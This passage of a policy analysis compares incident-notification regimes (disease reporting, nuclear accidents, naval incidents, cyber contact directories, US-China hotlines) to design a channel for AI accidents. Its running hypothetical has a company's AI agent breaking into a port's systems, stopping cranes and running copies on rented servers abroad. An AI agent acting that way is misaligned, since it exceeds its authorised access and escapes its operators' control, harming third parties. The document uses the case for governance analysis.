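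The deadlines are less strict than they look. "Immediately" and "forthwith" do not specify a number of hours. The Health Regulations set a limit of 24 hours, but it starts only when the state has finished assessing the event, and the article on notification sets no limit on the assessment. An annex requires each state to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but this is more a standard for its health service than a deadline in a particular case. Several governments tried to add a time limit on assessment during the talks on the amendments. In the proposals that WHO (2023) compiled, Russia and Malaysia suggested a limit of 48 hours, and India, the United States and New Zealand suggested the same limit in different wording. The final text has no such limit.

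The 1986 Convention is better suited to the first hours, when facts are scarce. A state has to notify even if a release is only likely, and its first message needs only the nature, time and place of the accident. Details such as the weather, the expected course of the release and its "assumed or established cause" follow as they become available. The state must then send updates and promptly answer questions from affected states. These duties cover accidents at private companies as well as government sites. If A and B had a similar treaty for AI, A would have to report the stopped cranes without waiting to learn why the freight company's agent had broken into the port's computers.

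Article 3 of the 1971 agreement (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*) also requires each government to tell the other when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if that could create a risk of nuclear war. In the port case, a similar clause would oblige B to contact A. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed the agreement as a model for the two countries.

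### How a state decides whether to report a disease

The Health Regulations have the most developed trigger of the five. National officials work through it in this order:

1. The country's surveillance system picks up an event, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths.
2. Officials check whether it involves smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). They must notify WHO of a single case of any of these, whatever the circumstances.
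3. If it does not, they check a longer list that includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and West Nile fever. Events involving these diseases always need a formal assessment. So does any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause is unknown.
4. The assessment consists of four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
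5. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. If not, officials reassess the event as they learn more, and should keep WHO informed in the meantime.

An annex breaks the four questions down into eleven smaller ones. The last is whether foreign officials or international media have requested more information about the event. A yes counts as a yes to the question about travel and trade, so such a request gives a state one of the two yes answers that would oblige it to report.

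States must always report the diseases on a fixed list, so officials don't have to make a judgement when they are most tempted to wait. In April 2009, American laboratories found a new influenza subtype in two children in California, both of whom had recovered. The United States notified WHO three days after the first finding. With only two mild cases, officials could have argued about the four questions for much longer. The virus went on to cause a pandemic. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, with a short list of events that would need no proof of harm.

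### SARS and Covid-19

Such a list covers only known dangers. The 1969 rules covered six diseases, including cholera, plague and typhus, according to Scoop's *UN Health Assembly Approves New Regulations for Public Health Emergencies* (2005). When SARS appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, it was not on the list, so China had no duty to report it. WHO heard rumours of the outbreak before the government reported 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals were treating far more patients than the authorities admitted. Later that month the authorities raised the city's count roughly ninefold.

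The 2005 revision dealt with both problems by extending the duty to unknown diseases and allowing WHO to act on unofficial reports, such as press articles, if it first asks the state concerned to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has.

Covid-19 was the hardest test of the new rules. On 30 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan shared a laboratory report that identified a patient's virus as the SARS coronavirus. It was actually a new, closely related virus, but the report as written called for immediate notification, which the rules required for even a single case of SARS. WHO instead learned of the outbreak the next day, from a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission and from an online disease-alert service. It asked China for verification on 1 January. Chinese officials took about twice the time allowed, replying on 3 January with a report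 of 44 cases. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or soon after, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission.

China maintains that it reported promptly. The treaty's wording leaves some room for that claim, because outsiders cannot tell when a state has finished its assessment. But WHO's right to ask questions clearly helped. WHO officially learned of SARS about three months after the first cases, and of Covid-19 within a few weeks of the first known ones. The internet and better laboratories in China probably account for some of the improvement.

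The earlier procedure, as WHO published it, already covered events of unknown cause. The 2024 amendments address the Wuhan case by adding "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause" as a particular example. States still put such clusters through the four questions, so another outbreak like Wuhan's would not trigger automatic notification. The amendments also say that if a state refuses WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments, which was previously optional. The amended text has been in force since September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to the WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

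### Chernobyl and the ruthenium cloud

The Soviet Union also had no treaty duty to report Chernobyl. The reactor exploded at 1:23 in the morning on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes at first suspected their own plant. After ruling it out, they used the mix of radioactive elements and wind records to trace the cloud to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

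States adopted the Early Notification Convention five months after the Chernobyl accident. It needed the consent of only three states to come into force, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs at once. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counts 133 parties, including four international organisations. If the Convention had applied at the time of the accident, the Soviet Union would have had to notify its neighbours that same day.

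The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident failed most clearly in 2017. In late September and October, monitoring stations across most of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactors and is not normally found in the air. No government had reported a release. Scientists from many countries pooled their measurements and used wind data to trace the source to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak complex reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. The cloud contained almost no other radioactive elements, which pointed to reprocessing, since a damaged reactor would have released many. In November, Russia's weather service confirmed high readings near Mayak. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, denied that there had been an accident, and no state has admitted to one since.

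Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the Convention. The duty to report covers a release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and the amounts that reached other countries were harmless. The government responsible decides this itself, in the first hours, when it has an incentive to judge the release small. Similarly, A could argue that a few stopped cranes are no danger to B.

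Outsiders detected both releases, but only the Soviet Union admitted to its own. It could not deny Chernobyl for long, because the reactor burned for days, the damage was visible from Western satellites, and Moscow was evacuating a city. The ruthenium release was brief and required no visible emergency measures abroad, so Russia could stay silent and face little beyond some bad press. Detecting a release does not by itself make the responsible government explain it.

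### A missile without a nuclear warhead

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed, flew more than 100 kilometres over Pakistani territory and came down near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan reportedly prepared to strike back before deciding that something was wrong. The Indian government said nothing until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had made the incident public, and then blamed a technical malfunction. India reportedly did not use the military hotline between the two countries. It later dismissed three air force officers.

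India and Pakistan had signed an agreement on reporting accidents, but it covers only those "relating to nuclear weapons", and the BrahMos carried no nuclear warhead. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to notify the other immediately of such accidents if they could affect the other's security, using the hotlines between their foreign secretaries and between their directors of military operations. A 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles. The agreement on nuclear accidents may also have lapsed before the launch. It runs for five years at a time, and *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a renewal up to 2022. That term would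 have ended in February, about two weeks before the launch, and it is unclear whether the governments had renewed it again.

So India probably broke no rule on notification, and the case shows a weakness in drafting more than in compliance. The negotiators defined a reportable accident by the type of weapon involved. Pakistani crews that night faced an unexplained missile and could not tell what it carried. A duty to notify based on what the other state can observe would have covered the launch.

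Article 3 of the US–Soviet agreement of 1971 is a trigger of that kind. Apart from the poorly documented story of the stray Soviet missile in 1984, there seems to be no public example of either government sending an accident warning under the agreement. Article 3 seems to cover the Norwegian rocket scare of January 1995, but Russia is not known to have told Washington. It is less clear whether it covers the American false alarm of November 1979, because there were no real objects to detect. The agreement's clause on planned launches has worked much better, probably because a launch notice reveals little and admits no fault.

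### Two navies and an annual meeting

The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is mainly a code of conduct, but it also includes a duty to report incidents. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships collided, and aircraft from both sides made mock attacks on ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the rules forbid simulated attacks, interference with the other navy's formations and shining lights at a ship's bridge. Each navy reports incidents through the other's attaché in its capital, and delegations meet once a year to review them.

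Naval staff negotiated the text in two sessions of nine days, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. At American insistence, the agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines. The Soviet side also wanted a minimum distance between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused. Russian officials were still asking for one in 2017.

Most accounts say that incidents then became rarer, but few figures support this. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop in the first decade without giving a figure. In 1985, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, called the frequency of incidents "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The most concrete total is more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, or about seven a year up to 2016. It comes from a book by the naval historian David Winkler,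 as reported in the Naval Historical Foundation's review *Incidents at Sea*. The total includes incidents with the Chinese navy, and it can't show a fall without a count for the 1960s made in the same way. What counts as reportable may also have changed once there was an agreement to report under.

Other causes could explain a fall in incidents. Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that Winkler attributed the incidents of the 1960s to the Soviet navy's rapid expansion and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973. By then Soviet captains also had more experience of the open ocean, and relations between the two governments were improving, which is partly why they could sign an agreement. Nobody can separate the agreement's effect from these others with only one pair of navies and no comparison group.

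There is better evidence that the annual review changed particular practices. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the meeting, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had reason to praise his own navy's policy, but the American concession makes his account more believable.

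*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the meeting also went ahead in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand new negotiations, and that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The Americans went but declined the lavish excursions of earlier years, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

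In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped, according to the American admiral in charge. Nearly all of this evidence is American. A reviewer for Air University calls Winkler's account one-sided and notes that the meetings had become almost a formality by the end of the Cold War.

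The annual INCSEA consultations continued with gaps, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports one as late as May 2021. By then they were doing less to restrain pilots. Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in April 2016, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. Such close passes are usually deliberate signals. A review can correct a captain's carelessness, but it is less useful when a government intends to frighten the other side.

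Eleven more NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The United States and China later set up maritime talks on the same pattern.

### What went with compliance

Five agreements and a handful of accidents are too few to show what makes governments report. The sample also over-represents failures, because timely notices rarely make news. Japan informed the IAEA of trouble at the Fukushima nuclear plant on the day of the tsunami in March 2011, which few people remember. This is weak evidence for the Convention, since the world was watching the disaster on television. Still, a few features recur in the cases where reporting went comparatively well.

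One reason to report an accident is that somebody else could find out about it. Two of the texts contain provisions meant to make this more likely. Under the 1986 Convention, the IAEA helps countries plan radiation monitoring if they have no nuclear industry but border a nuclear state that has not joined. Under the Health Regulations, each state should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when infected travellers or contaminated goods reveal a risk in another country, so a health ministry that hides an outbreak risks having another state report it.

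An international body can ask about an incident more easily than another state can. When one state asks another whether it caused an incident, the question sounds like an accusation, whereas WHO routinely asks governments such questions. The reporting state also doesn't have to work out whom to warn. It can send one message to the IAEA, which must pass it on to all the parties and to any other country that may be affected, and which keeps a list of contact points reachable at all hours. But such a body depends on the goodwill of the states it questions. In January 2020, WHO's leaders publicly praised China's openness while its officials complained privately that China was slow to share data, according to recordings that journalists later obtained. No comparable body exists between two nuclear rivals, and the US–Soviet and India–Pakistan agreements operate without one.

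Regular meetings may serve some of the same purpose for two rivals, because they give both sides a low-key occasion to complain. They can also keep an agreement up to date. American and Soviet officials met every spring and autumn in a commission on their arms agreements, and at one session in 1985 they signed a "common understanding" relating to the 1971 accidents agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

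The consequences of admitting an accident probably matter most. According to another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the two navies keep the details of their reviews private so that officers can speak frankly, and an admiral who concedes a point there loses little. India and Pakistan likewise agreed not to pass each other's accident reports to third countries, except where the environment, public health or safety is at stake. Reporting a disease outbreak can do a country great harm, because other countries respond by closing their borders. To limit this harm, the Health Regulations normally require a government that blocks travel or trade for more than 24 hours to explain its reasons to WHO within two days, and WHO can ask it to reconsider.

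In November 2021, South African scientists found a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, later named Omicron, and their government reported it on 24 November. Within three days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants. The restrictions did little to stop Omicron, which was already spreading elsewhere, but they gave other governments a reason to report late.

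## Communication channels for cyber incidents

Cyberattacks are the closest precedent for AI accidents. They unfold quickly, mostly on private companies' networks, and whoever is responsible can usually deny it. The 1986 Convention requires governments to warn others about radiation releases, but no worldwide treaty requires this for cyber incidents. Governments have instead set up voluntary channels at three levels: a few direct links between senior officials, directories of national contacts kept by international organisations, and correspondence between the technical teams that deal with attacks. On the night of the port accident, B could try all three.

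### Washington's cyber links with Moscow and Beijing

In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three communication links for cyber incidents. The first was a direct voice line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, for use in a crisis. The second was an exchange between the two countries' technical teams of details about malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory. The third used the nuclear risk reduction centres, which already had the equipment and duty officers to handle arms control notices, to send questions about serious cyber incidents. For example, if an American agency traces an attack to Russian addresses, it can send a question through the centre in Washington and receive the answer by the same route.

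The first reported use of the centres for this purpose came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. According to officials who spoke to reporters, the Obama administration told Moscow that it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against election systems, and that international law applied in cyberspace. The officials called the Russian reply noncommittal. Russian officials later offered to publish the correspondence, but the full texts do not appear to be public.

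The message was a warning, much like some that American presidents sent on the nuclear hotline. It could hardly have cleared up a misunderstanding, because Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September, and on 7 October the American government had publicly accused Russia of directing the hacking of political organisations. American officials saw no tampering with the vote count on election day, but nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether the message contributed to that.

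The route was also awkward because Russia's Defence Ministry runs the Russian risk reduction centre, which received Washington's complaint about the hacking. In 2018, the United States charged twelve officers of the GRU, the ministry's military intelligence service, over that hacking.

The line with Beijing had a narrower purpose. In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that each country would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity coming from its own territory. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side had responded. Officials could use the hotline to raise requests that had not been resolved, for example if American investigators asked their Chinese counterparts about an attack and heard nothing useful. Miller dates the line to 2016.

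The ministers met three times. In 2017, the first Trump administration replaced their dialogue with another, which met once. There seems to be no public record of either government using the hotline in a major incident. The hotline would have been too slow for the port, since B could have used it only after A failed to answer an ordinary request. But a regular review of response times would be easy to copy and would give officials a reason to answer.

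### Directories of contacts

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China. They adopted 16 non-binding measures on cyber security in 2013 and 2016, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. One is for each state to name a point of contact. Most name a technical contact in their emergency response team and a policy contact in their foreign ministry. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) reports that about 60% of the states had named someone by 2015, and that all but one have now done so.

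The OSCE has tested these contacts since 2016 and now does so twice a year. In the simplest test, contacts have 24 hours to confirm that their details are correct. In harder tests, they have 48 hours to deal with an invented cross-border incident, using standard message templates. OSCE staff give governments anonymised figures on participation and response times, but only Pleil's summary of a "good response rate overall" is public.

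The OSCE does not count how often states use the contacts for real incidents, but a few states have described their experience. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic warned other members about attacks on hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Germany has shared information about major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for German towns. The German and Czech messages were fairly easy to send, because a country that reports an attack on itself admits no fault. In the port case, however, A would have to report harm caused by one of its own companies.

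Under a separate OSCE procedure, a state that suspects another can privately ask for an explanation, ask the other to stop, or ask for help. Officials rehearsed this in exercises in 2024 and 2025, and Pleil reports that everyone took part constructively. But as of December 2025 no state had used the procedure in a real case, although two members, Russia and Ukraine, were at war. *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the OSCE's own project page, says the network has "significant untapped potential". The OSCE reports that 63 representatives from 41 states attended the network's annual meeting in June 2026.

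China and the United States both belong to the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asia-Pacific security forum that keeps its own list of contacts. The United Nations also has a global directory, which a group of government experts proposed in 2015 and which opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute. By February 2025 it had contacts from 116 states, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). Russia, which claims credit for the idea, put the number at 125 in July 2026, according to the UN transcript *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. That is about two-thirds of the UN's members, and growth has slowed.

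An official in one state can use the directory to look up another state's diplomatic or technical contact and write to them directly. Russia's contacts are its foreign ministry and national computer incident centre, according to its Permanent Mission to the United Nations.

The UN's disarmament office tests the directory by e-mailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It ran the first such test in June 2024 but does not seem to have published any response rates. In July 2026, the Dominican Republic asked for the figures to be shared, because a listed contact may not be available at all hours. Russia wanted states to receive the results so that they could replace contacts who no longer respond. UNIDIR (2023) had warned before the launch that contact details go out of date. Even a perfect response rate would be weak evidence that contacts would reply fast enough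 in an emergency, since a contact who takes 23 hours passes the test but would be too late to help a port whose cranes have just stopped.

The directory's members also disagree about what it is for. Russia describes it as an alternative to publicly blaming states for cyberattacks, and complained at a July session that some governments ignore Russian requests for political reasons. Germany said at the same session that a state it did not name kept sending identical requests, even after the German cybersecurity agency had replied and suggested another authority that could help. Russia and Germany may have been describing the same correspondence. Britain said at the previous meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, that a state may reasonably choose not to use the directory if an attack is clearly part of another government's campaign, and that the directory does not limit anyone's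 right to assign blame in public.

Small countries also worry about having too few staff to handle requests. Nauru said the same few people often handle its cyber security, diplomacy and digital policy. Too many requests could keep them from defending their own networks. An AI channel open to many states would need some limit on trivial or repeated messages.

In 2025 the working group that had created the directory finished its work and handed over to a permanent successor, the UN's Global Mechanism on cyber security. The Mechanism held its first full session in July 2026, and its working groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). The organization worries that decision-making by consensus will slow progress. The mandate includes regular tests and simulation exercises. The first simulation took place in March 2025, and Canada supported a second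 for autumn 2026.

States have not yet agreed on a standard message, though UN staff circulated a draft in March 2025. Thailand would like the message to state its urgency and confidentiality. Russia thinks the draft is adequate for diplomats but that technical contacts need more precise data. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chairs the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security until the end of 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. She also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Her holding both roles may make it easier to extend the directory to AI incidents if the members want that.

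### Emergency response teams

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) do most of the practical work in a cyber incident. In the port case, B's national team would first collect what it could from the port's computers, such as the network addresses the intruder used, the accounts it logged in with and digital fingerprints of any files it left behind. The team would send these to its counterpart in A, marked with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard for showing how widely the recipient may share information. A's team would then find out which internet provider or cloud company runs the addresses and ask it to save its records and cut the intruder off, all without anyone having to say who is to blame.

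National cyber incident response teams often stay in touch when their governments barely speak. The teams of China, Japan and South Korea signed a cooperation memorandum in December 2011. The next year, a dispute over islands in the East China Sea badly damaged relations between Beijing and Tokyo. The three countries' leaders held no joint summit between May 2012 and November 2015, but the teams kept meeting. Teams from China and Taiwan have also taken part in the same annual Asia-Pacific drill, even after Beijing cut off official contact with Taipei in 2016. This is good evidence that the teams kept their working relationships, but weaker evidence that they helped each other in serious incidents, because most of what they exchange is confidential.

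Political disputes can also disrupt cooperation between technical teams. FIRST, the main worldwide association of response teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Export controls on AI are a central part of the rivalry between the United States and China, so a technical channel for AI would probably need an explicit exemption for safety messages.

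Where relations are good, direct technical help seems to matter more than any directory. The Dominican Republic drew this lesson from a ransomware attack on public services in Latin America a few years ago. It sees confidence-building measures as mainly preventive. They had made governments readier to offer and accept help, but the help came from technical teams working with each other. After a 2025 attack on its health system, Tonga also got help quickly from partners it already knew.

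### Who did it, and who can say so

Investigators can trace an attack to a computer fairly often, but it is harder to show who was controlling that computer, and harder still to show what they intended. Attackers can reuse another group's code, plant phrases in a foreign language or work through computers they have broken into. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian officers with the attack. Pleil adds that no such deception has yet led to a wider conflict. This is some reassurance, though governments may be more patient with a disrupted ceremony than with an attack during a military crisis.

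The state that ought to send a warning may not know what happened. State A's foreign ministry could honestly tell State B that A's government was not involved and still be wrong, since diplomats do not always know what their own intelligence services are doing. The state may also know but be unwilling to admit it. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and halted container terminals run by the Danish shipping group Maersk. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military nearly eight months later, and Russia denied it. If they were right, the attackers probably lost control of the malware, because it also hit Russian companies. In that case, Russia could not have warned other states without admitting to the attack.

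The state that receives a message still has to decide whether to believe it. Miller notes that a government planning an attack could use a hotline to deceive its target, and having a contact's name and telephone number does not prevent this.

Asking a question can also warn the attacker. If B asks about a particular network address, A learns that B has found it. If A's spies were behind the intrusion, they can abandon the address and hide the rest of their work better. The OSCE procedure keeps the question confidential, but A still receives it. B could reveal less by leaving out the address and saying, for instance, only that cranes at a certain port had stopped and that some of the traffic came from A, but A's engineers would then have less to work with.

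AI will probably make all of this harder, because AI systems are becoming more autonomous and opaque, as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) points out. Investigators can usually assume that a person chose the target of ordinary malware, but the freight company's agent chose the port's crane system itself.

### What an AI channel could borrow

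Pairing a diplomatic contact with a technical one would suit AI well, because B's leaders and B's port engineers need different messages. An AI channel should also have regular tests, preferably with a time limit of minutes instead of a day and results both governments can see.

Cyber diplomats have also learned not to wait for agreed definitions. The OSCE states once hoped to write a common glossary, and a Serbian team collected more than 2,000 national terms and their meanings. But the members have dropped the goal of shared definitions, which tend to reflect political differences. The states of the Americas, however, agreed on a common scale for incident severity. The United States and China can't yet agree on what to call AI, so a severity scale may be a better place to start.

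The biggest difference between a cyber incident and an AI accident is where the evidence is. After an ordinary intrusion, much of it is on the victim's computers. After the port accident, B's team could see the commands that reached the crane system but not the instructions the freight company had given its agent, or the steps the agent had planned. The company or the developer of the agent's model would hold those records. Even A's response team could see them only if the companies cooperated or the law compelled them to. If the agent ran on downloaded weights, the model's developer would have no logs. UN members have so far been wary of giving companies a formal place in their arrangements. Dominioni lists China and the United States among the states that reacted cautiously to proposals such as dedicated contact points for the private sector.

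The technical details that response teams exchange may also be less useful for AI incidents. The fingerprint of a malicious file helps other defenders only if the same file turns up again, and an AI agent can write new code for each target. Its accounts and behavior would probably be better clues. Details of any software flaws it exploits would still be valuable. China, the Netherlands, Singapore and others wanted the UN to make reporting such flaws a separate confidence-building measure, but members did not agree.

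Even after the flaw is repaired, stopping the agent requires somebody to cancel its logins and shut down the servers it runs on. In the port case, the copies were on rented servers in several countries. A hotline between A and B would not reach those countries, but the response teams' network might.

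## Why calls go unanswered

The United States and China have had a secure line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The equipment works, but in most emergencies nobody in Beijing with the authority to speak has taken the call. China's armed forces have mostly stopped talking to the Americans as soon as a crisis began, although its technical response teams kept in touch with their neighbours through several political crises.

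### From Belgrade to the balloon

Washington and Beijing announced the leaders' line in April 1998, two years after a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. Kevin Chen, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that President Bill Clinton used it that year to ask President Jiang Zemin to help talk Pakistan out of testing nuclear weapons, but Pakistan went ahead with the tests.

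In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, but many people in China never believed this. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who refused to answer for several days. A government using an AI accident channel would also be saying, much as Clinton was, that the harm was a mistake, and it might not be believed either.

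On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador's call. Michael Green, who worked on Asia for the White House at the time, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Chinese President Jiang Zemin and failed.

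American defence officials then spent years asking for a line of their own, and the two sides agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008. A year later, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, and the US military called China. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled in *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. Neither side seems to have tried the defence line.

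In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China fired missiles into the surrounding seas and cancelled several sets of military talks. Neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

Six months later, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. American diplomats asked about it and at first got no answer. Chen thinks Beijing did not see the balloon as a serious matter. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023, and within hours Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and his ministry later said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange.

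Beijing said the balloon was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course, while Washington called it a spying device. President Joe Biden later said that Xi Jinping had not known where it was. If Biden was right, the case is much like the port accident. Something from one country strayed into another, and the first country's leader could not have explained it in the early hours because nobody had told him.

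### The steps of a defence call

The Defense Telephone Link is a procedure for arranging a conversation, which the two ministries extended to video in 2015. It has four steps:

1. One ministry asks the other for a call or videoconference between senior officials.
2. The other decides whether to hold it.
3. Staff on both sides agree on a time.
4. The officials talk over an encrypted line.

The 2008 agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, though it doesn't prevent officials from talking immediately. *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, a study in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, adds that every step needs bureaucratic approval in Beijing. If B's defence minister asked for a call at three on Monday morning, an hour after the cranes stopped, A's minister could wait until three on Wednesday morning to reply and still be within the rules.

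David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered the Americans' test calls and thanked them for holiday greetings. When the subject was more sensitive, they said they would check with their leadership, and "nothing would happen". So a successful test call shows that the line is staffed, but the staff may still lack the authority to discuss anything sensitive.

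### Who may speak for China

China Brief sorts Chinese military hotlines by the rank of the people they connect:

| Level | Known links | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | United States, Philippines, Russia | Reaches the top political leadership directly | Slow approval, with a 48-hour window to respond; heavy political signalling |
| Defence minister | United States, ASEAN, Japan | Reaches a senior official | The minister has little authority over the armed forces |
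| Theatre command | None | Could manage a regional crisis | No precedent |
| Navy and coast guard | Philippines, Vietnam | Knows conditions at sea | Long chain of command; calls often fail |
| Brigade and battalion | India | Knows the facts on the ground | Set up case by case, without formal rules |

Americans may be surprised that China's defence minister has so little power, because their own defence secretary gives orders to the armed forces. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs. When China Brief published its table in 2024, the defence minister, Dong Jun, was not a member and his work was mostly diplomacy, so Austin was asking to speak to somebody who could not have decided anything.

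Even incoming messages go through the Party. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed in *China* (Mishra, 2024), said that a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, reportedly receives defence messages first and decides which military body should get them. Zhao cautioned that little is public about these arrangements.

Lower-level officials have good personal reasons to stay silent. Freeman and McFarland write that an official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence, so everyone waits until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington similarly says that nobody wants to be the one to report bad news to their superiors. Such reluctance would delay a warning even if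 the official at the desk wanted to help.

### The Chinese case against hotlines

Chinese strategists also have principled objections to hotlines. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol close to China's coast and near islands that it claims. Beijing wants the patrols to stop, and the risk of a collision is one of the few things that might make Washington hesitate. A reliable hotline would reduce that risk for the Americans, who could fly closer and then call to ease tensions if something went wrong. The phrase "seatbelts for speeders" expresses this view that a safety device encourages drivers to go faster. Zhao reports that Chinese leaders fear a hotline would encourage close-range surveillance in this way. Green, on the American side, describes the same logic, saying that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous".

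The argument is coherent, but it depends on how many more collisions the line would lead to. If a working line halved the chance that a collision leads to fighting, the overall danger would fall unless the line also encouraged so many extra or closer flights that collisions more than doubled. Nobody has measured either effect. But Beijing could accept that the line would reduce the danger of war and still object to it, because it regards the flights themselves as a harm.

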